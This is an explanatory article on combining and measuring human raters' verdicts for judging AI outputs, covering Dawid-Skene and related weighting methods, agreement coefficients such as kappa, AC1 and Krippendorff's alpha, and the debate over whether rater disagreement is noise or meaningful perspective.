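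The model assumes that each item has one true answer, c, which occurs with overall frequency π(c). Rater w gives the answer k with probability e(w, c, k), taken from row c of that rater's matrix. The model also assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. The probability of all the verdicts on one item is therefore the sum, over every possible true answer c, of π(c) multiplied by the e values for those verdicts. Multiplying these sums across all items gives the likelihood of the whole data set. Dawid and Skene use expectation-maximisation (EM) to look for the frequencies and matrices that maximise this likelihood.

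For example, suppose five raters have each judged the same 100 outputs. A majority vote provisionally labels 40 as fails and 60 as passes. The maximisation step treats these labels as correct and counts how often each rater gave each answer.

| Rater | Said "fail" on the 40 provisional fails | Said "fail" on the 60 provisional passes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 (90%) | 6 (10%) |
| B | 32 (80%) | 6 (10%) |
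| C, D and E, each | 24 (60%) | 6 (10%) |

The expectation step uses these figures to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item. Suppose A and B failed an output but C, D and E passed it, so its provisional label is "pass". The odds of a fail start at 40 to 60. A's verdict multiplies them by 90/10, or 9, and B's by 80/10, or 8. C, D and E each pass 40% of failing outputs and 90% of passing ones, so each of their verdicts multiplies the odds by 40/90. The result is (40/60) × 9 × 8 × (4/9)³, or about 4.2 to 1, which is an 81% chance that the output fails. A and B overturn the majority's verdict because they are better at catching failures.

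In the next maximisation step, this output counts as 0.81 of a fail and 0.19 of a pass. The passes from C, D and E now count mostly as mistakes, which lowers these judges' estimated ability to catch failures. The two steps repeat until the figures barely change, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

A single accuracy figure for each rater would have produced a different answer. A matches the provisional labels on 90 of the 100 outputs, B on 86, and C, D and E on 78 each. Weights calculated from those figures put the chance of a fail at 45%. The confusion matrices do better here because they show that C, D and E are lenient, so a pass from them is weak evidence.

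Real raters can be lopsided in this way. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives a matrix for 18 people who judged whether chemical compounds were appropriate to synthesise. They recognised 90.5% of the compounds in the more common category but only 71.7% of those in the rarer one. If four such raters split two to two, majority vote is tied. But the matrix and the categories' frequencies give a 78% chance that the compound belongs to the rarer category, because the raters seldom choose that category by mistake.

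### When the estimates can be trusted

The EM procedure always returns numbers, but several sets of numbers may fit the verdicts equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one set.

The likelihood doesn't determine which label means pass and which means fail. It stays the same if the two labels are swapped and every rater's matrix is reversed to match, so a crowd of good raters looks identical to a crowd that always gives the wrong answer. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, explain that starting from the majority vote normally avoids the reversed solution. This relies on the majority being right most of the time, so the method can correct the majority verdict on individual items but not a crowd that is generally wrong.

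With two possible answers, there must also be at least three raters. Each rater has two unknown error rates, and the frequency of fails is also unknown, so two raters leave five unknowns. Their verdicts can form only four combinations, whose frequencies must add to 100%. The data therefore provide three independent figures, which many different values of the unknowns would fit perfectly. Three raters leave seven unknowns and provide seven figures, which is just enough if all three do better than guessing and both answers occur. If raters judge different items, those items must also overlap enough to compare the raters.

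The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With ten, each rater's confusion matrix contains 90 separate probabilities, too many to estimate from one person's 30 judgements. Zheng and colleagues found that most raters in their data sets had judged only a few items, while a small number had judged a great many.

Finally, the model depends on raters making their errors independently. If three raters copy from one another or misread the same instruction, their agreement looks like accuracy. The procedure then gives them more weight and a dissenter less, which can make the result worse than a simple majority vote.

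### Difficult items and careless raters

In the basic Dawid-Skene model, a rater is equally likely to make a given mistake on an easy item and a hard one. Jacob Whitehill and colleagues changed this in 2009 with GLAD, which gives each rater an ability a and each item an easiness b. The chance of a correct verdict is 1 / (1 + e^(−ab)). For someone with an ability of 2, this is 88% on an item with an easiness of 1, but 62% on one with an easiness of 0.25. When good raters disagree about an item, GLAD can lower its estimate of the item's easiness instead of its estimate of a rater's ability.

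However, b is always positive, so a rater with positive ability is never right less than half the time. GLAD can describe an item that reduces good raters to guessing, but not one that misleads them. Wullschleger and colleagues also tested models from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. The simplest of these replaces the product ab with the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty, so the chance of a right answer falls below half when the difficulty is higher than the ability.

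MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues proposed in 2013, deals with people who click without looking. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the right answer or spams, choosing from personal habit regardless of the item. Suppose someone answers properly 20% of the time and otherwise clicks "pass" 95% of the time. They pass 96% of good outputs and 76% of bad ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by only about 1.3. They fail 24% of bad outputs and 4% of good ones, so a fail multiplies the odds that an output is bad by 6. MACE can therefore give little weight to most of a spammer's verdicts and still use the few informative ones. For a task with ten possible answers, it needs ten figures per rater, compared with 90 for Dawid-Skene.

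### How much better than majority vote?

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five data sets. The clearest gain came from a task in which three raters decided whether two product listings described the same product. Only about one pair in eight matched, so a program that always answered "different" would have been 88% accurate. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of its claimed matches that are real. Majority vote scored 59%, GLAD 60% and Dawid-Skene 72%. Raters could tell two products apart by one visible difference but had to check everything to confirm a match, so they were good at recognising different products and poor at recognising identical ones. A confusion matrix can represent this pattern, unlike a single accuracy figure.

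The gains elsewhere were less consistent. When 20 raters judged whether a tweet was positive about a company, majority vote was right 93.3% of the time and Dawid-Skene 96.0%. On judging how relevant a document was to a topic, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 54% to 61%, but a method that gave each rater a single accuracy figure lowered it to 48%. On rating how adult a website was, all ten methods scored between 35% and 37%. If raters shared a standard for "parental guidance" that differed from the answer key's, no weighting of their verdicts could have recovered the key's answers.

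Gold questions added little when the panels were large. Raters in the tweet study first took a 20-question test, and initializing Dawid-Skene with their scores changed its accuracy from 96.0% to 95.9%. With twenty verdicts per item, the method could already identify the reliable raters.

Wullschleger and colleagues made a newer comparison in November 2026, using six data sets with known answers. The F1 scores below are percentages.

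| Task | Verdicts per item | Majority | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Look-alike animals | 5.0 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 10.0 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Small photographs, few raters | 3.0 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |
| Small photographs, many raters | 51.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

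The largest gains were on music, where raters varied most in accuracy. With 51 verdicts on each photograph, the majority was almost always right, so there was little room for improvement. The improvements on the text task were small enough to be due to chance.

Dawid-Skene did best of these four methods on the look-alike animals and worst on the photographs with few raters. The amount of data per person probably explains the difference. Twenty people supplied the animal labels, averaging about 2,600 verdicts each, so the method could learn which species each person confused. The 747 people who labelled the photographs averaged only about 200 verdicts each. The advantage of weighting over majority vote also grew as the researchers replaced more of the animal raters' verdicts with random ones.

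Majority vote therefore remains a reasonable choice for some tasks. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines the labels of eleven language models, uses it partly because earlier studies found that it could beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good raters. Majority vote is also quick and easy to explain. A developer can run both majority vote and a method such as Dawid-Skene, then inspect the items on which they differ, which are usually a small part of the data.

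Ratings on a scale need separate treatment. Dawid-Skene treats each point on a five-point scale as a separate class, so it doesn't assume that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. *AGORA* (2026) shows that this model is wrong when the underlying quality varies continuously. But methods designed for numbers don't always beat a plain average. When raters scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, Zheng and colleagues found that a plain average was off by 12.0 points, while the three methods that estimated raters' quality were off by 12.2 to 16.4.

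### When most of the panel is wrong

These weighting methods need many verdicts from the same people and work poorly when generally reliable raters share a false belief. Prelec and colleagues wanted a rule that could work on a single question. For example, they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, since people on both sides were about equally confident.

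Their "surprisingly popular" rule asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 65 people in 100 say yes and, on average, expect 90% of the others to agree. The 35 who say no expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 83% for yes and 17% for no. "Yes" got fewer votes than predicted and "no" got about twice as many, so the rule picks "no".

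The rule works because people who know about Harrisburg tend to know that others will get the answer wrong. People who have never heard of it have no reason to expect much disagreement. The minority's extra knowledge therefore shows up in the predictions but not in the majority vote.

Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer. They use an idealised model to compare Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In both cases two-thirds of people vote yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest vote no with a confidence of 5/6. A rule that uses only those figures must give the same answer to both questions, and so get one wrong. People's predictions of the vote can separate the two cases. In the model, 67% would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 95% if it were, so people who are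 unsure predict a figure in between. For Columbia, the corresponding figures are 17% and 67%. The actual vote is 67% in both cases, so "yes" is less popular than predicted for Philadelphia and more popular than predicted for Columbia.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted something close to an even split, so the rule usually chose the same answer as majority vote. For the artworks, the rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%, which corrected for the professionals' shared caution.

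A similar approach might help with an AI answer that sounds right but contains an error only a few raters can spot. The panel would have to include some of those raters, and they would have to realise that the others were likely to miss the error. The developer would also have to ask every rater a second question about every item.

### Free-text answers

Voting works when raters choose from a list. If they write answers in their own words, there may be no identical answers to count. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* (*Information Systems Research*) addresses this with a method called AQER. Several people answer the same factual questions, and the method estimates, without an answer key, how good each person is at answering them. It can then grade a language model's answers to the same questions.

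AQER converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It averages the embeddings for each question to make a synthetic exemplary answer, which serves as the crowd's verdict. It then scores each person by how close their answers are to these averages, recalculates the averages with more weight on people with higher scores, and repeats the scoring and averaging, as Dawid and Skene do.

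A version of the jury theorem applies to this averaging. The researchers measure similarity with the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. If M people's answers have an average similarity s to the true answer, and their errors are independent, the similarity of their averaged answer to the true answer is roughly s / √(s² + (1 − s²)/M). With s = 0.5, this gives 0.79 for five people and 0.93 for twenty. Averaging helps because independent errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone makes.

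To test the method, the researchers had two groups of 40 people read short Wikipedia extracts and answer 15 questions from memory. Two experts marked the answers. AQER's scores for each person had a correlation of 0.95 with the experts' marks in one group and 0.92 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. ChatGPT-4o-mini, used as an AI judge, reached 0.89 and 0.79, but it is a small model and now well out of date.

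BLEU, a measure designed to check translations, did even worse, with scores of 0.69 and 0.65 for the version that compares single words. It treats every other person's answer as a correct reference, so two people who make the same mistake can both score well. An earlier method by Li and Fukumoto, which also weights answers by their estimated quality, came closer to AQER, with 0.90 and 0.79.

Most of AQER's success came from the initial average, and reweighting improved its performance by only 1% to 2%. In simulations, the method failed when a large share of the answers were biased or correlated. Even "I don't know" can cause this, because many people may write it in nearly the same words. Two answers can also have very similar embeddings when only one is right, such as "The dose is 5 mg" and "The dose is 50 mg". The experiments mainly show that AQER can tell good answerers from bad ones over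 a set of questions, which is easier than catching one wrong number.

### Treating disagreement as error

All these rules assume that each item has one best answer and that raters who give a different one are mistaken or lack information. Majority vote discards the minority's verdicts on one item at a time. Dawid-Skene also lowers the estimated accuracy of people who are often in the minority, which reduces their influence on all other items. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of ability can be biased against people who hold valid minority views. AQER's designers restrict it to questions with one correct answer. If a question had two, the average could fall between them.

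A calculated probability can make it harder to notice when raters disagree because they hold different views, rather than because some are mistaken. Suppose seven of ten raters call a reply rude and three don't. If the developer assumes that each rater is right 70% of the time, the weighted vote gives a 97% probability that the reply is rude. The same calculation could be sensible for a question such as whether a picture contains three chairs. But if the three dissenters understood the reply and simply don't mind sarcasm, there is no right answer to estimate, and the developer needs a different kind of rule. Before using any of these methods, the developer has to find out whether the raters are making mistakes or hold different views.

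## How is disagreement measured, and when does it carry information?

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same verdict. Raters sometimes agree by chance, which inflates this percentage, so researchers use agreement coefficients that compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

### Agreement between two raters

The best-known coefficient is Cohen's kappa:

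κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agreed. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs. Both pass 90, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the outputs. But each rater passes 95%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

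Raters who agree on nearly everything can get a very low kappa if most verdicts fall in one category, a problem researchers call the kappa paradox. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), raters agreed on 95% of cases but had only a moderate kappa. The paper advises reporting percentage agreement and a coefficient called Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test for models that locate events in videos, replaces kappa with AC1 because its raters found most items acceptable.

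AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. The reasoning is that raters guess only on hard items, and lopsided verdicts suggest that few items are hard. In the example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.89.

The raters agree on 90 of 100 outputs in every row below, and each fails the same number.

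| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Kappa | AC1 | When one rater fails an output, the other does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |

AC1 is slightly higher in the first row, where the raters never agree on a failure, than in the second, where they agree on half of the failures. The kappa of −0.05 therefore matters to a developer who wants to find failures. The paradox misleads only readers who take a low kappa as proof that the raters disagreed often. Publishing the counts would let readers see both how often the raters disagreed and how often they agreed on a failure.

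In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently judged whether each of 568 human-written and 340 AI-written criticisms was correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the human-written criticisms (kappa 0.12, AC1 0.81) and 87.6% of the AI-written ones (kappa 0.47, AC1 0.84).

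The percentages and the AC1 figures are nearly the same for human-written and AI-written criticisms, but the kappas differ widely. The published figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a fifth of the time if a human wrote it and a little more than half the time if an AI did. Kim and colleagues rely on AC1, which is reasonable for showing that most criticisms are sound, but the same data don't reliably show which human-written criticisms are wrong. The instructions may have contributed to the disagreement, since they told the scientists to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had even slight doubt, and people differ in how easily they doubt.

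### Larger panels and rating scales

Kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, even if they judged different items, and starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between verdicts picked at random from the whole data set. For categories, the disagreement between two verdicts is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference, so a 1 and a 5 count as sixteen times as far apart as a 4 and a 5. In the first row of the table, Dₒ is 0.10. The 200 verdicts include 190 passes and 10 fails, so two picked at random differ 9.55% of the time. Dₑ is therefore 0.0955, and alpha is also about −0.05.

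The intraclass correlation (ICC) is another measure for ratings. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the items. The version that matters here divides the variance between items by the sum of that variance, the variance between raters, and the residual variance. If one rater gives three replies 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the replies identically, but the ICC is only 0.67 because the second rater scores every reply one point higher.

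Alpha and the ICC can both be low just because the items are similar. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored the evidence and explanations that language models produced for German fact-checks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by an average of only 0.84 points, yet alpha averaged 0.157. AC2, a version of AC1 for scales, averaged 0.764. The raters probably agreed that most of the outputs were about equally good. Their scores would be good enough to report the outputs' general quality, but not to decide which output was best.

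Labels such as "substantial agreement" are only conventions, and they hide these differences. On one widely used scale, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is substantial. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) states that anything above 0.6 is almost perfect, then describes its own kappa of 0.68 as substantial. Klaus Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. His advice is sensible if the goal is one correct label per item, but a low alpha doesn't show developers why the raters disagreed.

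### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, or whether different raters, or the same rater on another day, would give the same verdicts. Validity is whether the verdicts measure what the developer wants to know. When at least 18 of 20 qualified raters agreed on a wrong answer in the Java experiment, their verdict was reliable but invalid.

Agreement among a language model's repeated verdicts doesn't show that they are correct. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had a Gemini model judge three times how far each chatbot reply went to please the user. The three votes agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's, but for more than two raters) of 0.826. A model with a consistent bias would score just as well. The model also matched the consensus of five people with a kappa of 0.78. This is weak evidence of validity, because the people agreed with each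 other much less and the panel included Keough and three of Keough's relatives.

Raters can also disagree while the panel's result is reliable. Suppose 60% of a population finds a joke offensive. Two people picked at random will disagree 48% of the time, but in each of two random panels of several hundred people, about 60% will find the joke offensive. If the developer wants to know how opinion divides, that result can be reliable and valid even if the kappa between individual raters is low.

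### Why raters disagree

One cause of disagreement is carelessness. The best test is to show the same item again later, without warning. Someone who was guessing will often give a different answer, while someone with a firm opinion will usually repeat it. However, a rater who always clicks "pass" is also consistent, so the developer also needs gold questions, which have known correct answers.

Careful raters can disagree because they interpret an unclear question differently. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed people images with labels such as "bird" or "nurse" and asked whether each label applied. A painting of a bird divides raters who can all see what it is, because the question doesn't say whether depictions count. The researchers combined the verdicts from two versions of the task and required two-thirds of raters to agree. Of 10,668 pairs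 of images and labels, 38.5% had no clear verdict. That share would be lower for ordinary images, since contestants had picked these to catch a computer's labelling mistakes. "Unsure" answers also counted against a clear verdict. If a more precise question removes most of the disagreement, the wording was the cause.

An ambiguous item supports more than one reading even when the question is clear. Each rater may feel unsure about it, but a single verdict doesn't record that. *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023) describes a tool that asks raters for a range instead, from the lowest to the highest position the item could reasonably have on a scale. Wide ranges that overlap suggest an ambiguous item, while narrow ranges that are far apart suggest that raters are sure of different answers.

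The fourth cause is a difference in values. For example, some raters mind sarcasm and others don't. Their verdicts tend to be stable, and on a rating scale the votes may form two peaks with few in the middle. But two peaks can also appear when raters interpret the question in two ways. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four people rated how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their scores were −3, −1, 4 and 5. This split doesn't involve values, and perhaps arose because two raters compared the topics and two compared the exact meanings.

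Written explanations can help show whether raters disagree because someone made a mistake or because more than one answer is reasonable. In a data set called VariErr NLI, which Leonardelli and colleagues also describe, four people judged whether one text followed from another and explained each answer, producing 1,933 explanations for 500 pairs of texts. In a second round, all four judged whether each answer made sense given its explanation. A rater who rejects their own explanation in the second round probably made a mistake in the first. If the others accept an explanation for an answer they didn't choose, the pair of texts probably has more than one reasonable answer. Explanations provide evidence that votes alone can't, but collecting and judging them is slow, and a persuasive explanation might lead raters to accept a poor answer.

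Developers can also check whether raters' answers differ by group. Careless errors shouldn't depend on where raters live, so a split between countries suggests another cause, though not necessarily a difference in values. For example, Parrish and colleagues point out that people in different regions have different names for the same bird.

How a developer should respond when raters give different answers depends on why they differ. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) propose measuring ambiguity and disagreement separately for each item, then collecting more context for the ambiguous items and having raters discuss the ones they disagree about. These remedies aren't interchangeable, because more context won't settle a difference of values and discussion can't supply information missing from the item.

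### The case for keeping disagreement

In "Truth Is a Lie" (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that researchers were wrong to assume that every item has one true label and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. They had asked crowds and medical experts to identify relations in sentences from medical texts, such as whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. Tightening the instructions could make people agree, but only by hiding the vagueness of some sentences.

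CrowdTruth counts how many raters choose each relation for a sentence, and raters can choose more than one. It treats the counts as a vector and scores each relation by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the relation's axis. If eight raters choose "treats" and six choose "prevents", the vector (8, 6) has a length of 10, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.6. If every rater chose only "treats", its score would be 1. The scores measure how clearly the sentence expresses each relation. CrowdTruth can also identify poor raters by checking who disagrees with the others even on clear sentences.

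Larger panels made it harder to blame disagreement on a few bad raters. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski (2019) collected 50 ratings for each of several hundred pairs of sentences, asking how likely one was to be true given the other. Disagreement often persisted as they added ratings and varied the amount of context. The following year, Yixin Nie and colleagues released ChaosNLI, with 100 judgements on each of 4,645 items. The best language models of the time were nearly perfect on items where people agreed but barely beat random guessing where they disagreed most. An average score over all the items would have hidden this gap, and a single "correct" label was a poor standard for testing a model on a contested item.

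Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile (2023) call this general approach perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect and study many verdicts but may still reduce them to one label. In the strong form, they keep the verdicts separate through training and testing. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) lists benefits that researchers have found, including more accurate models, better-calibrated confidence, and a record of minority opinions. It also warns that the approach raises ethical questions. A data set that preserves every view will also preserve prejudiced ones, and somebody has to decide whether those should count.

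### The case that much of it is noise

Ordinary mistakes can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose every item has a right answer and each of five raters gets it 80% of the time. They will be unanimous on only a third of the items and split three to two on about a quarter. A researcher could mistake those splits for differences of opinion. Panels of 50 or 100 measure the split much more precisely, but they can't show by themselves whether people guessed, because a hundred people guessing will split about evenly, just as a hundred people with evenly divided opinions would.

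People also disagree with themselves. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, examined 1.8 million online comments that raters had marked as toxic or not. In about 100,000 cases, the same person judged a comment more than once. When a comment split raters roughly 60 to 40, people who judged it again changed their answer 29% of the time. Two different people would disagree about such a comment just under half the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters could therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently.

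In 2009, Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman argued that if raters agree on easy items and guess on hard ones, testing a system on the hard ones mostly measures how well it matches the guesses. They proposed using disagreement to identify the hard items and leave them out.

Gordon and colleagues object to leaving difficult comments out of the test, because users will still post them afterwards. Leaving them out makes the system look better without improving how it handles the cases people argue about. They also point out that changing one's judgement isn't always an error. A fact-checker may judge an article differently on a second reading because another part of it stood out.

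There is also direct evidence that some disagreement is stable. In a competition organised by Leonardelli and colleagues, the winning team found that showing a language model examples of a rater's earlier answers greatly improved its predictions of that rater's other answers, which would not happen if disagreement were all noise. Age, gender and similar details added almost nothing. These results can't distinguish a difference of values from a habit such as avoiding the ends of a scale.

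The share of disagreement that comes from raters' own inconsistency varies a lot between tasks, and developers can measure it by having the same rater judge some items twice. The remaining disagreement may still come from a badly worded question, so a developer should read some of the raters' reasons before calling it a difference of values.

### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists agree with one another more than a crowd does, using AI replies to people describing mental-health problems. They wrote 90 prompts and collected a reply to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, 360 in total. Three certified psychiatrists practised applying a common set of rules in a 90-minute session, then rated every reply on eight five-point scales without knowing which model had written it.

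Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. The ICC across all ratings was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation came from differences between the replies. Averaging their scores would raise the reliability to 0.525, which is still only fair by the usual standards. Agreement was lowest on the scales most relevant to safety, with an ICC of 0.186 for the severity of potential harm, 0.161 for its likelihood, and 0.087 for whether the reply was clear about an AI's limits. The highest ICC for any scale was 0.295, for active listening.

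The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where their scores had an average deviation of 0.60 points, and least about replies on ADHD, where the average was 0.46. The difference is probably real but small.

On the scale for an AI's limits, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist believed was right.

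Alpha for this scale was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as disagreement worse than chance. Psychiatrists who each score consistently can still produce a negative alpha. If A always gave a 4 and C always gave a 2, alpha would be close to −1, because two scores for the same reply would always differ, while two scores picked at random would match about half the time.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held incompatible professional philosophies, which better instructions could not reconcile. This is only partly convincing for the scores on the AI's limits. A rule stating whether a reply must include an explicit reminder of those limits would probably have brought the scores much closer together. A and C would still disagree about whether the rule was a good one, but the developer would know to settle that question. Separating the effect of the unclear question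 from that of differing values would take a second round of ratings under a more precise rule.

The results for the harm scales are harder to interpret. C's average scores were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little variation between replies and tends to lower the ICC. The paper also describes 5 as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether C found nearly all the replies safe or nearly all dangerous. The study does show that replacing a crowd with experts doesn't guarantee a single answer, even after training, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

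### Scoring a system against the vote distribution

If the disagreement is worth keeping, the developer needs a way to score a system against it. One option is to have the system predict the share of raters who will give each answer (the vote distribution) and then measure how far off the prediction is.

Researchers first used cross-entropy to compare the system's predicted share for each answer with the actual share among raters. It multiplies each actual share by the logarithm of the predicted share, adds the results and reverses the sign. The score mixes the system's error with how contested the item was. If raters split 60 to 40 and the system predicts exactly that, the score is 0.67, whereas a correct prediction of a unanimous vote scores 0. The score is also infinite if the system predicts 100% for one answer and even one rater disagrees.

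The Manhattan distance avoids both problems by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. An exact prediction always scores 0. Predicting 100 to 0 when the vote was 60 to 40 scores 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8. For ratings, the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the answers are. If every rater gives a reply a 4 for sarcasm, predicting that they all give it a 5 scores 1, while predicting that they all give it a 1 scores 3. The Manhattan distance would be the same for both predictions.

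A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has tested systems in this way. The first, in 2021, combined six text and image data sets, of which only the one on humour involved subjective judgement. The second, which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) reports, focused on subjective tasks such as detecting misogyny and hate speech. The third, in 2025, covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one text follows from another. It scored systems with the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances instead of cross-entropy, and added a second task, predicting each rater's answer.

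Fifteen teams submitted predictions in 2025. On the sarcasm data set, which raters scored from 1 to 6, the winning system had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.75, compared with 1.17 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution. On the irony data set, which had two possible answers, the winning Manhattan distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. This means the winner's estimate of the share of raters who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points, and the baseline's by 26.

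These errors are partly due to the small size of the panels. Most of the irony items had about five raters. If the wider population is evenly split on an item, a system that correctly predicts 50% will still miss the result of a five-person panel by 19 points on average. Some of the winner's error therefore comes from chance in who was on the panel, and no system could remove it.

Predicting individual raters' verdicts was harder for irony. The winning system got 29% of the verdicts wrong, compared with 32% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Systems did much better on paraphrase and on whether one text follows from another, but the same four people had judged every item in those data sets, and the best systems also used the raters' written explanations. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so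 the competition didn't test whether a system could predict a new rater's verdicts.

### Accuracy against each rater's settled view

Even if a system predicts the vote perfectly, a website still has to remove a comment or leave it up, and if opinion is divided 60 to 40, many people will object to either decision. Gordon and colleagues therefore ask how many people would agree with the system's decision. To allow for raters who answer inconsistently, they compare the decision with each rater's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the item many times.

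Their method, disagreement deconvolution, starts with the repeat items. Let p be the chance that a rater's answer differs from their primary label. When someone judges an item with two possible answers twice, the two answers differ if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability r = 2p(1 − p). The researchers observe r and solve for p:

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For the toxic comments that split raters 60 to 40, r was 0.291, so p is about 0.18. The slips can then be removed from the vote. If a share v of raters called a comment toxic, the share who hold that view is (v − p) / (1 − 2p). For v = 0.6, this is about 65%, leaving 35% who think the comment acceptable. The paper's worked example gives 54% and 28%, which don't follow from its formula. If the minority's share of the vote is less than p, the method treats all minority votes as slips and counts the item as unanimous.

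Finally, the researchers draw a new set of labels from the corrected distributions and score the system against them in the usual way. An item with a 65 to 35 split now has some labels of each kind, so any single decision will be wrong for some people.

They applied this to a popular toxicity classifier and measured its ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against the primary labels. Its recall, the share of "toxic" labels that it matched, fell from 83% to 50%.

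Most of that fall has little to do with the classifier. The researchers also scored an imaginary system that always gives the majority's answer. It would match only 49% of the "toxic" primary labels, because many of those labels come from people who object to comments that most others accept. The table shows how often such a system would agree with people on four other tasks.

| Task | Before removing slips | After removing slips |
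|---|---|---|
| Choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in a small photograph | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Rating how adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Judging whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

Almost everyone agrees on word meanings, so an ordinary accuracy score is fine there. For credibility, removing the slips reduces disagreement a lot, but more than a third of the labels still conflict with the majority, so the credibility row gives support to both sides of the argument about noise.

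Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary system's results as the best that any classifier could achieve. That is true of its accuracy but not of its ROC AUC of 0.734, because the imaginary system outputs only yes or no. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them could score higher.

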